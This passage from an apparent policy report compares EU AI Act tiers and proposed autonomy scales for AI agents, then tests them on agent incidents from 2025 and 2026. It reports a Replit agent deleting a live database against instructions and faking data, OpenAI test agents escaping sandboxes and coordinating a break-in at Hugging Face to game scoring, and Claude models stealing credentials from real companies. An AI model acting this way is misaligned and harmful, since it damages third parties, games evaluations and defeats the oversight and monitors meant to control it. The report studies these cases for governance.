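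A further problem is that a system's behaviour can change in use. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on whom the recruiter interviews and, after six months, begins to favour graduates of two universities, though nobody has altered its software. If the provider foresaw this kind of adaptation and assessed it before sale, the original assessment still stands. If not, the change may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes in behaviour cannot be traced does not currently meet the act's requirements. On that reading, many agents that learn from their users could not lawfully do high-risk work once the duties begin.

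### The argument that the act already covers agents

Nannini and colleagues nevertheless think the act deals with agents in principle, because its definition of an AI system covers them. In their view, providers lacked guidance on how to comply. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues, who are critical of the EU AI Act, welcome the presumption in the European Commission's draft guidelines that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The Commission would apply it particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

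But this makes the class depend on how broadly a company markets its agent. Suppose one company advertises its agent for any business task, which includes ranking job applicants. That agent is high-risk, so it must keep logs and let a person stop it. Another company sells its agent only to programmers and clearly excludes every listed use, so that agent is not high-risk. The second agent could wipe the furniture shop's records just as easily, and it may well have wider access to the shop's systems.

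The rules for general-purpose models fill part of this gap. Under the code of practice, providers have to test a model with the tools it might have as part of an agent, and check for risks such as collusion with other AI systems. Some safeguards also work best at the level of the model. If a developer trains a model not to reveal private data, every company that builds an agent on it benefits. The attacks that agents made on outside companies during tests in 2026 resemble the cyber risks that the code covers.

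A model's provider can test whether the model tends to delete files without asking, but it can't foresee that the shop will give the agent the password to its only copy of the customer records. Losing those records may be serious for the shop, but it is not a systemic risk. The act therefore covers agents best when they do a listed kind of work or when their failures could affect society at large. Neither set of rules fits well when an agent does serious but local damage in an ordinary business.

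Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group makes both the agent and the model inside it. If a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that unclear boundaries between authorities could delay action when an agent causes harm.

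Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, along with the people it affects. Much of that list describes permissions, which the act does not use to assign a class.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them.

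| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay was needed because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, as were official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to Nannini and colleagues, most of the main standards were still confidential working drafts in early 2026, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. Lawmakers decided that starting on time would raise costs too much.

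The EU's tiers have a record of classification problems, but there is no record yet of whether the high-risk tier prevents harm, because no provider has had to meet its duties. The original bans have applied since February 2025, but they cover only a few practices. If a biased hiring tool harmed applicants in 2026, that would be evidence that such tools are dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the duties had failed. The studies of unclear cases show that firms will have trouble classifying their systems, but not how misclassification will affect people.

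That evidence will also accumulate slowly, because the duties mostly do not apply to systems already on sale. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An agent whose developer redesigns it every few months would lose this exemption much sooner than a simple scoring program that nobody updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

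## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents, from 2023

The AI Act does not class an ordinary coding agent as high-risk, no matter how little its user supervises it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed scales that would grade such an agent by its autonomy, but none of the scales has become law. Some of the groups want to help designers, some want to settle who should pay for damage, and some want to identify agents that nobody should build.

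### What an AI can do and what people let it do

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Its main scale, developed at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and whether they do so on narrow or general tasks. A second scale describes how people work with the system.

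| Level | Role of the AI | Example from 2023 | A risk at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Typing in a text editor | Nothing new |
| 1 | Tool | Grammar checker | People lose skills |
| 2 | Consultant | Model that writes code when asked | People trust it too much |
| 3 | Collaborator | Chess program that a player trains with | People treat it as a person |
| 4 | Expert | System that leads a scientific project | Mass job losses |
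| 5 | Agent | Personal assistant that acts on its own | It pursues goals nobody intended |

In their account, greater capability "unlocks" a higher level of autonomy but doesn't require people to use it. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive would still need a car with no automation. They also assume that an AI at Level 5 behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them, so an agent that runs unattended but doesn't know when to consult people has no obvious place on the scale.

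Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, proposed another scale, from L0 to L5, that also mixes freedom with competence. An L3 agent can recognise that a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed its test agents at only L2 because they could not reliably do this, although they sent email, managed files and ran commands by themselves. A regulator who set stricter duties at higher levels of this scale would be too lenient with these agents, which rank low partly because they lack a safeguard.

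Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the level as the developer's choice. They keep the model, tools and computer the same and change only the user's role. In their example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How they produce the report | Example in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
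| L2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | GitHub Copilot's coding agent |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off | Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft |

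The two scales apply the word "consultant" to different parties, which can confuse readers who compare them. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that responds when a person asks it to, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an agent that runs the project.

Voyager is at the top level, L5, but it can do no harm beyond losing a game. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 may be justified in a closed environment like this, or where a person's involvement would introduce errors. They also note that the difference between L4 and L5 can be very small. They reason that an L4 agent that could earn money by itself after one simple approval would pose similar risks to an L5 agent that needed no approval.

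Their proposed autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but is meant to show only that the agent stays at or below a certain level. An independent body would run private tests. If the tools or the environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. For example, a certificate for a coding agent that works on a copy of the furniture shop's website would lapse once someone connected the agent to the live database. The renewal rule handles the fourth test well, whether a class stays right after a change, but the shop makes the connection, and the developer may never hear of it.

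The five levels have had some use without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts them, with stricter controls at higher levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). An agent is graded on each dimension, and the four grades form its "agentic profile", much as the four-stage model of 2000 gave a system four levels instead of one. Lassiter and Bent note that the grades of autonomy come from the driving levels. At the fourth of the five grades, for example, a system does every task by itself in certain circumstances, and someone oversees it in all others.

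A profile can distinguish the robotic lawn mower from an unattended coding agent, because the mower has simple goals and does only one thing. But a regulator who wants to assign duties to a class would have to decide how to combine the four grades, and whether a high grade for generality should matter as much as one for efficacy.

### Who pays for the damage

In the 2024 workshop paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed a scale for a narrower purpose, to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. They modelled it on the UK's vehicle laws, which move responsibility from the person in the car to the company once the car drives itself. A 2025 policy brief from the think tank Interface, also titled *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, develops the paper's idea further.

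Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. Reasonable care depends on what the defendant could control. The scale therefore has five levels based on how wide the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can reach. The user is mostly liable at the lower levels, and responsibility shifts to the companies that built the agent at the higher ones. A court would look first at the furniture shop's owner if the owner had read and approved the command that deleted the customer records, but it would look harder at the developer if the agent had run all night and the owner had no way to intervene.

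The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility begins to move away from users. Its summary puts this at Level 3, but its main text still treats users as in charge at Level 3 and moves liability away from them at Levels 4 and 5. For Level 5, the main text also considers strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Interface expects such a scale to encourage better controls. A developer who faces a higher standard of care at Level 5 might prefer to sell a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money. Tesla's history suggests that a developer could instead add approval prompts that hardly anyone reads, describe the user as in control, and leave the user with the liability.

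The opposite danger is that users who bear no liability will deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Interface recognises this and wants neither side to be completely free of responsibility, so users would still have to take care in choosing and deploying an agent. It also points out two limits of the comparison with cars. The UK authorises self-driving cars before use, but nobody does this for agents, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe. There was also still little evidence in 2025 of how well the UK's liability rules worked.

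The EU's revised product liability rules, by contrast, do not depend on a system's level of autonomy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but that a revised Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product. Member states must write the revised directive into national law by December 2026. Under it, the producer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, even if the defect arose from what the system learned after sale. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect.

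The directive would not help the furniture shop, though, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The shop would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law, where it would again matter who controlled the agent.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines, and also argue against building fully autonomous ones. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses which of several paths the program takes. At the third, it chooses a tool and its settings, and at the fourth it decides which of the available functions to run, when and for how long. At the fifth, it writes new code and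 runs it.

They argue that language models give wrong and inconsistent answers at every level of autonomy. As a model controls more, one mistake can cause others, and people have fewer chances to notice. An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal confidential information, then use it to damage the victim's finances or choose further targets. A system free to write and run any code might even override human control. They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

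An agent's mistakes accumulate over a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a supervisor caught nine in ten of its mistakes, it would finish with none uncaught about 90% of the time. Both figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes its own, though coding agents often do so by running tests. The 90% figure also assumes an unusually attentive supervisor.

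Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusion on a review of research, news and product descriptions, and did not measure harm at each level. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as an agent's usefulness to a blind person on a busy staircase. Information theft can also happen well below the top level. OWASP's email assistant, for example, could leak private messages without writing any code.

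### One coding agent on two scales

If the furniture shop's coding agent has to ask the owner before every command, Feng and colleagues would give it a low level, however capable it is. On the Hugging Face scale it would be at the top, because the model writes new code and the program runs it. If the owner switches the approvals off and the agent stops only when it needs a password, it rises to about L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale and stays at the top of the Hugging Face scale.

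A second agent handles refunds overnight. It chooses among five fixed functions, and people can intervene only by switching it off. It is L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but only fourth of five on the Hugging Face scale, because it cannot write code. The two scales therefore rank the supervised coding agent and the refund agent in opposite orders.

The scales conflict because they measure different things under the same name. One measures how often the user takes part, while the other comes closer to measuring permissions, because an agent that can run new code can do nearly everything its computer can. The Hugging Face paper limits the top level to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent in a sealed test environment. But it does not specify which constraints are enough, and the scope of a ban would depend on that. Without the qualification, a ban would cover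 almost every coding agent on the market.

### Limiting the number of steps

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes regulating autonomy more simply, by limiting how many actions an agent takes before a human intervenes. The limit is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes rather than ordinary accidents.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, thinks training compute, the AI Act's main threshold for models, is insufficient for agents because they gain much of their skill from computation they do while working. Counting that computation instead is difficult because its effect varies from model to model, several copies of an agent can work on the same problem at once, and an agent can save the results of one run for the next. An agent can also retrain itself on its best plans and then carry them out with very little computation.

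Osogami proposes to judge sequences of actions, whatever the situation in which they begin, because developers know which actions they have made available to an agent. Forbidding agents to bring about dangerous states of the world would require regulators to list those states, and nobody can list or observe them all.

The rule extends an agent's autonomy one action at a time. A sequence of actions is "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. If experience shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then sequences of *T* actions count as acceptable, and an agent may take *T* actions by itself. After enough safe use at that length, the limit can rise to *T* + 1. Osogami compares this to allowing models trained with 10²⁵ operations because models trained with 10²⁴ have proved safe.

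Under one version of the proposal, developers would file three things with a regulator:

- the action space, which lists what the agent may do by itself;
- the autonomy limit, the longest sequence allowed before a human has to intervene, with an explanation of how the developer counts actions;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as tests and records of past use.

For the refund agent, the action space might be "look up an order, refund up to €50, send a message". The limit might be ten actions, and the evidence several months of records of nine-action runs. The regulator would approve each type of agent separately, so an agent that controls machinery could have a much lower limit than one that only writes text.

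### How much evidence the rule needs

The condition that *all* shorter sequences be safe is very demanding. An agent with 20 possible actions has 20¹⁰ possible sequences of length ten, or about 10¹³. Records of a billion different sequences would cover about 0.01% of them. Every further step multiplies the number of sequences by 20. A real coding agent has far more than 20 possible actions, because each command it types can be different.

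Osogami gives a formal reason why evidence from tested sequences might also apply to untested ones. Let *g*(*z*) measure the danger of a sequence *z*, which is acceptable if *g*(*z*) is zero or less. Let *d* be the distance between two sequences, and assume that their danger differs by at most that distance. If a tested sequence *z*₀ is safe with a margin of 1, so that *g*(*z*₀) ≤ −1, then every sequence within a distance of 1 is acceptable, because *g*(*z*) ≤ *g*(*z*₀) + *d*(*z*, *z*₀) ≤ 0.

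Whether this works depends on how distance is measured. The simplest version of the rule uses the difference in length, so two sequences of the same length are at a distance of zero and the assumption requires them to be equally dangerous. Reading ten files would then be exactly as dangerous as deleting ten. Comparing the actions themselves would be more realistic, but testing a sequence would then provide evidence only about others much like it, and the 10¹³ sequences would again be too many to cover by testing.

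Osogami claims that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, including more that is dangerous, but not that length measures danger directly. The proposal depends on two assumptions that regulators would have to check by experience. The first is that no single action can cause a catastrophe from a safe state, and the second is that a safe sequence leaves the world in a safe state. An agent whose possible actions included launching a nuclear weapon would violate the first assumption, so Osogami would prohibit such agents outright.

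A defender could reply that an agent uses only a small part of the possible sequences, so the evidence needs to cover only those. By the same arithmetic as for driverless cars, a billion runs without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about three runs in a billion end in one. This is a good reply for ordinary failures but a weak one for existential risk, partly because even one catastrophe in a billion runs would be far too many. The arithmetic also works only if future runs resemble past ones, and Osogami warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well, or act harmlessly until a certain date.

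### Osogami's own caveats

Several agents can together do what none of them is allowed to do alone. When one agent passes its results to another, Osogami proposes joining their actions into a single graph and limiting the graph's size. A central controller could count the actions, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without coordinating. A thousand such agents, each limited to ten actions, could make 10,000 changes to the same shared files without breaking the rules.

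Osogami also concedes that the rule cannot stop people who deliberately evade it, and would rely on legal penalties to deal with them. It is also an open question how to make an agent reliably stop at its limit. One suggestion is that the agent count its own actions and shut itself down, but a counter in separate software would be safer because the agent would not be responsible for enforcing its own limit.

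Which actions to count is also undecided. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as a request to another program, because it makes little sense to count every word an agent generates while it reasons. But a coding agent can put a thousand deletions into one script and run the script as a single action. Osogami answers that an agent is not fit for use if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can make sure each one is safe. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out the shop's coding agent even with a limit of one step.

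When an agent reaches its limit, it may consult a human and continue under careful supervision. This depends heavily on how closely the human supervises. If the owner clicks "continue" without looking, two approved runs of ten steps amount to one run of twenty.

Osogami calls the proposal a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of agents' autonomy. Even if it worked, it would not prevent most of the harm that agents can do to an ordinary business. For example, the email assistant described by OWASP can leak its user's secrets in only two actions, a search and a message.

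### Reading the code

Any of these scales would be more useful if an outsider could check an agent's level. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to check it by reading code instead of running agents. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, and three researchers scored each one on five attributes.

The table's last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the three agreed. It is 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agreed.

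| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scored highest | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed in advance | No limit on their exchanges | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
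| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Visibility | User can follow what it does | Keeps no records | None | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial. Agreement was lowest for actions, the attribute that most closely indicates how much damage an agent could do. Developers often add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so the code that determines what an agent can do may be spread across several places.

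Code inspection costs little and avoids the risk of running a possibly dangerous agent. But the inspector needs the code, which a commercial developer may not want to share, and cannot see how the agent behaves in use. Even a correct reading of the code can mislead, because in two of the applications one agent consulted a person while others did the work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. Reading code can't settle this, and the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

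### Testing the agent

Feng and colleagues object that code shows too little about how an agent and its user work together. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If not, a user helps a little more in each round, first with approvals and then with advice, until the agent reaches that rate. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

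This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability, because a weak agent needs more help and therefore gets a lower level. For example, a careless agent might be set up to work all night without asking anyone, and fail most of its tasks. The evaluation could put it at L1 or L2, although in use it has as much freedom as an L5 agent and makes more mistakes.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures their "time horizon", which people often mistake for autonomy. It is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert a working day. Some researchers have defined autonomy levels by task length, from a few minutes at the lowest level to weeks or months at the highest.

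A long time horizon shows that an agent could work alone for a long time, but not that anyone lets it. A model might finish a day's work in 20 minutes while its user approves every command. This report therefore counts time horizon as a measure of capability rather than autonomy. Regulators can still use it as a warning, because people have more reason to leave an agent alone once it can finish long tasks.

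### One setting

How long agents run and how closely people watch them depend largely on the user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble, which on the 1978 scale is a move from approval to something like a veto.

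The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

In these cases, the user rather than the developer changed the product's level by choosing a setting. The equivalent in AutoGen is a single parameter with three values. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, one set to "terminate" asks only whether to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't ask. Even with "always", a developer can let the agent continue by itself if nobody answers in time.

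A level assigned at the time of sale can become wrong as soon as a user changes the agent's settings. Feng and colleagues' certificate would partly solve this by stating the highest level an agent can reach. But if users can turn off approvals in most coding agents, most of those agents would get the same high level, including those whose users read every command. A developer could have its agent certified at a lower level by removing the option, but would probably lose customers to competitors that kept it.

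Regulators might have more success with a product's default setting. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight. Exceptions included Composio, which repeatedly overrode the default of running an agent's code inside a protective container.

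## Both schemes tested on agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and September 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents had damaged or broken into real computer systems. A regulator could have classified each agent by its autonomy on Feng and colleagues' L1 to L5 scale, or by its use under the EU AI Act's tiers.

### A deleted database on Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted a live database anyway. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, it also fabricated data that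 covered up the error. The entry refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand after the agent told him that a rollback would not work.

Lemkin's instruction would put the agent at L4 at most, where a user approves anything consequential. In practice it ran at L5, because the instruction was the only thing restricting its access to the database. A regulator who read the instruction would therefore have assigned the agent a lower level than one who read the logs.

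Under the AI Act, the agent would not be high-risk, because building business software is not a listed use. If the incident happened in December 2026, the transparency duties would apply, and Replit would have to make sure Lemkin knew he was dealing with an AI system, which he already knew. Even if the high-risk duty of human oversight had applied, it would have helped only if Replit had met it with a technical block rather than advice to supervise the agent.

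Replit's own remedies addressed the cause more directly. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This changes the agent's permissions and would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Replit also improved its rollback system, so that a deletion does less damage, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

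The public evidence is mostly Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's posts, though NDTV reports that Masad promised a full postmortem. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around these controls and broke into OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security team received an alert on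 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, and linked the alert to the attack the next day.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact the report, although the researchers say that they disclose any redaction important to their conclusions.

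The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Many already had a passing answer, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

These agents were at L5 because nobody approved their actions. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include testing a model's hacking skills, so the application tiers would not have covered them. The model that led the attack was for internal research only, but it was comparable in scale to one of OpenAI's leading models, so it would almost certainly exceed the act's threshold for models with systemic risk. If the act covers models used only for internal research, Article 55's duties, such as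 evaluating the model and reducing its risks, would have applied.

OpenAI was evaluating its models when the harm occurred, so a duty to evaluate would not have prevented it. The duty to reduce risks addresses the cause more directly. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

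### Claude and Gemini in outside tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a Claude model entered the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Staff had found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

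| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company, deleted records, and continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
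| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real |

In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional organisation. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

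Anthropic changed its diagnosis between the two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. The internal model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

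In a similar case, Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May 2026 during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the incident when Google confirmed it in September. The test's fictional company had the same name as a real one, and internet access was again open by mistake. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information.

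Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the name confusion at several AI companies to a single test scenario. It argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real company had weak security and most advanced models could break in. This is fair about the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why some stopped and others continued.

Like OpenAI's agents, the Claude and Gemini agents were at L5 and had no listed use, and at most the duties on models with systemic risk would have applied. Those duties fall on the company that provides the model, not on an outside evaluator. Anthropic could have met them by checking Irregular's network before the tests began, but a general duty to reduce risks might not have led anyone to do so.

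### What set these agents apart

Nearly all the agents that did no harm in these tests were just as autonomous as those that did. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At OpenAI, 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined the attack, or between 1% and 4%, which is hundreds of times Anthropic's rate at the same autonomy level. The comparison is rough because the companies set different tasks and OpenAI's agents drew one another in, but the difference must come from something other than autonomy level.

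One likely cause is that the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). At least some of the unsolved tasks were impossible. Several of the Claude runs also went wrong after the model could not reach its intended target, and the early Opus 4.6 had no way to abandon the exercise. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task cannot be done.

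Permissions mattered in every case. Replit's agent had access to a live database, Irregular's test machines had an open internet connection, and agents in OpenAI's sandboxes could reach the internet through a shared service. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But unauthorised actions also occurred without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took such actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

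The number of agents mattered only at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones none could have reached alone, sometimes because one agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. Each Claude run involved a single agent. Neither the autonomy levels nor the EU's tiers depend on how many copies of an agent run at once.

The safeguards around a model also greatly affected its behavior without changing its level of autonomy. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The model itself mattered too. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

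A defender of autonomy levels could reply, probably correctly, that none of this would have happened if a person had approved each important step. Anthropic accepts that a human participant would likely have realized from how far Mythos 5 went that the exercise had become real. High autonomy may have been close to necessary for these break-ins, though it was far from sufficient.

But that point is hard to turn into a useful duty. The evaluators wanted to know what the models could do alone, so approving each step would have defeated the purpose of the test. Watching from outside is difficult for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Within two or three days, Irregular runs thousands of simulations, all full of suspicious activity because hacking is the task. The real attacks usually came hundreds of turns in. A reviewer who could read 100 runs a day would come across fewer than one incident in 100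 working days.

Software can do some of that watching, but not every monitor is reliable. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A second kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Whether EU law covers a model in testing

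The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are the only part of the act that clearly fits the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These duties have applied since August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office could not formally enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The European Commission says the duties apply well before a model goes on sale, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

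Some scholars doubt that those powers extend to an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The act is a product law, built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and a company testing a model in its own laboratory has done neither. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase written for planned trials. It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when an agent escapes.

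The Commission has a good argument about the duties, because a provider can hardly assess and reduce a model's risks before release if its obligations begin only at release. A company could also avoid the rules indefinitely by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. The Commission's case on the market powers is weaker, since withdrawing or recalling a model that was never on sale would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as limits on internet access until the problem is fixed.

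Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the act's definition are vague or undefined. The definition includes deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Credential theft might qualify, depending on how the credentials are used.

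OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

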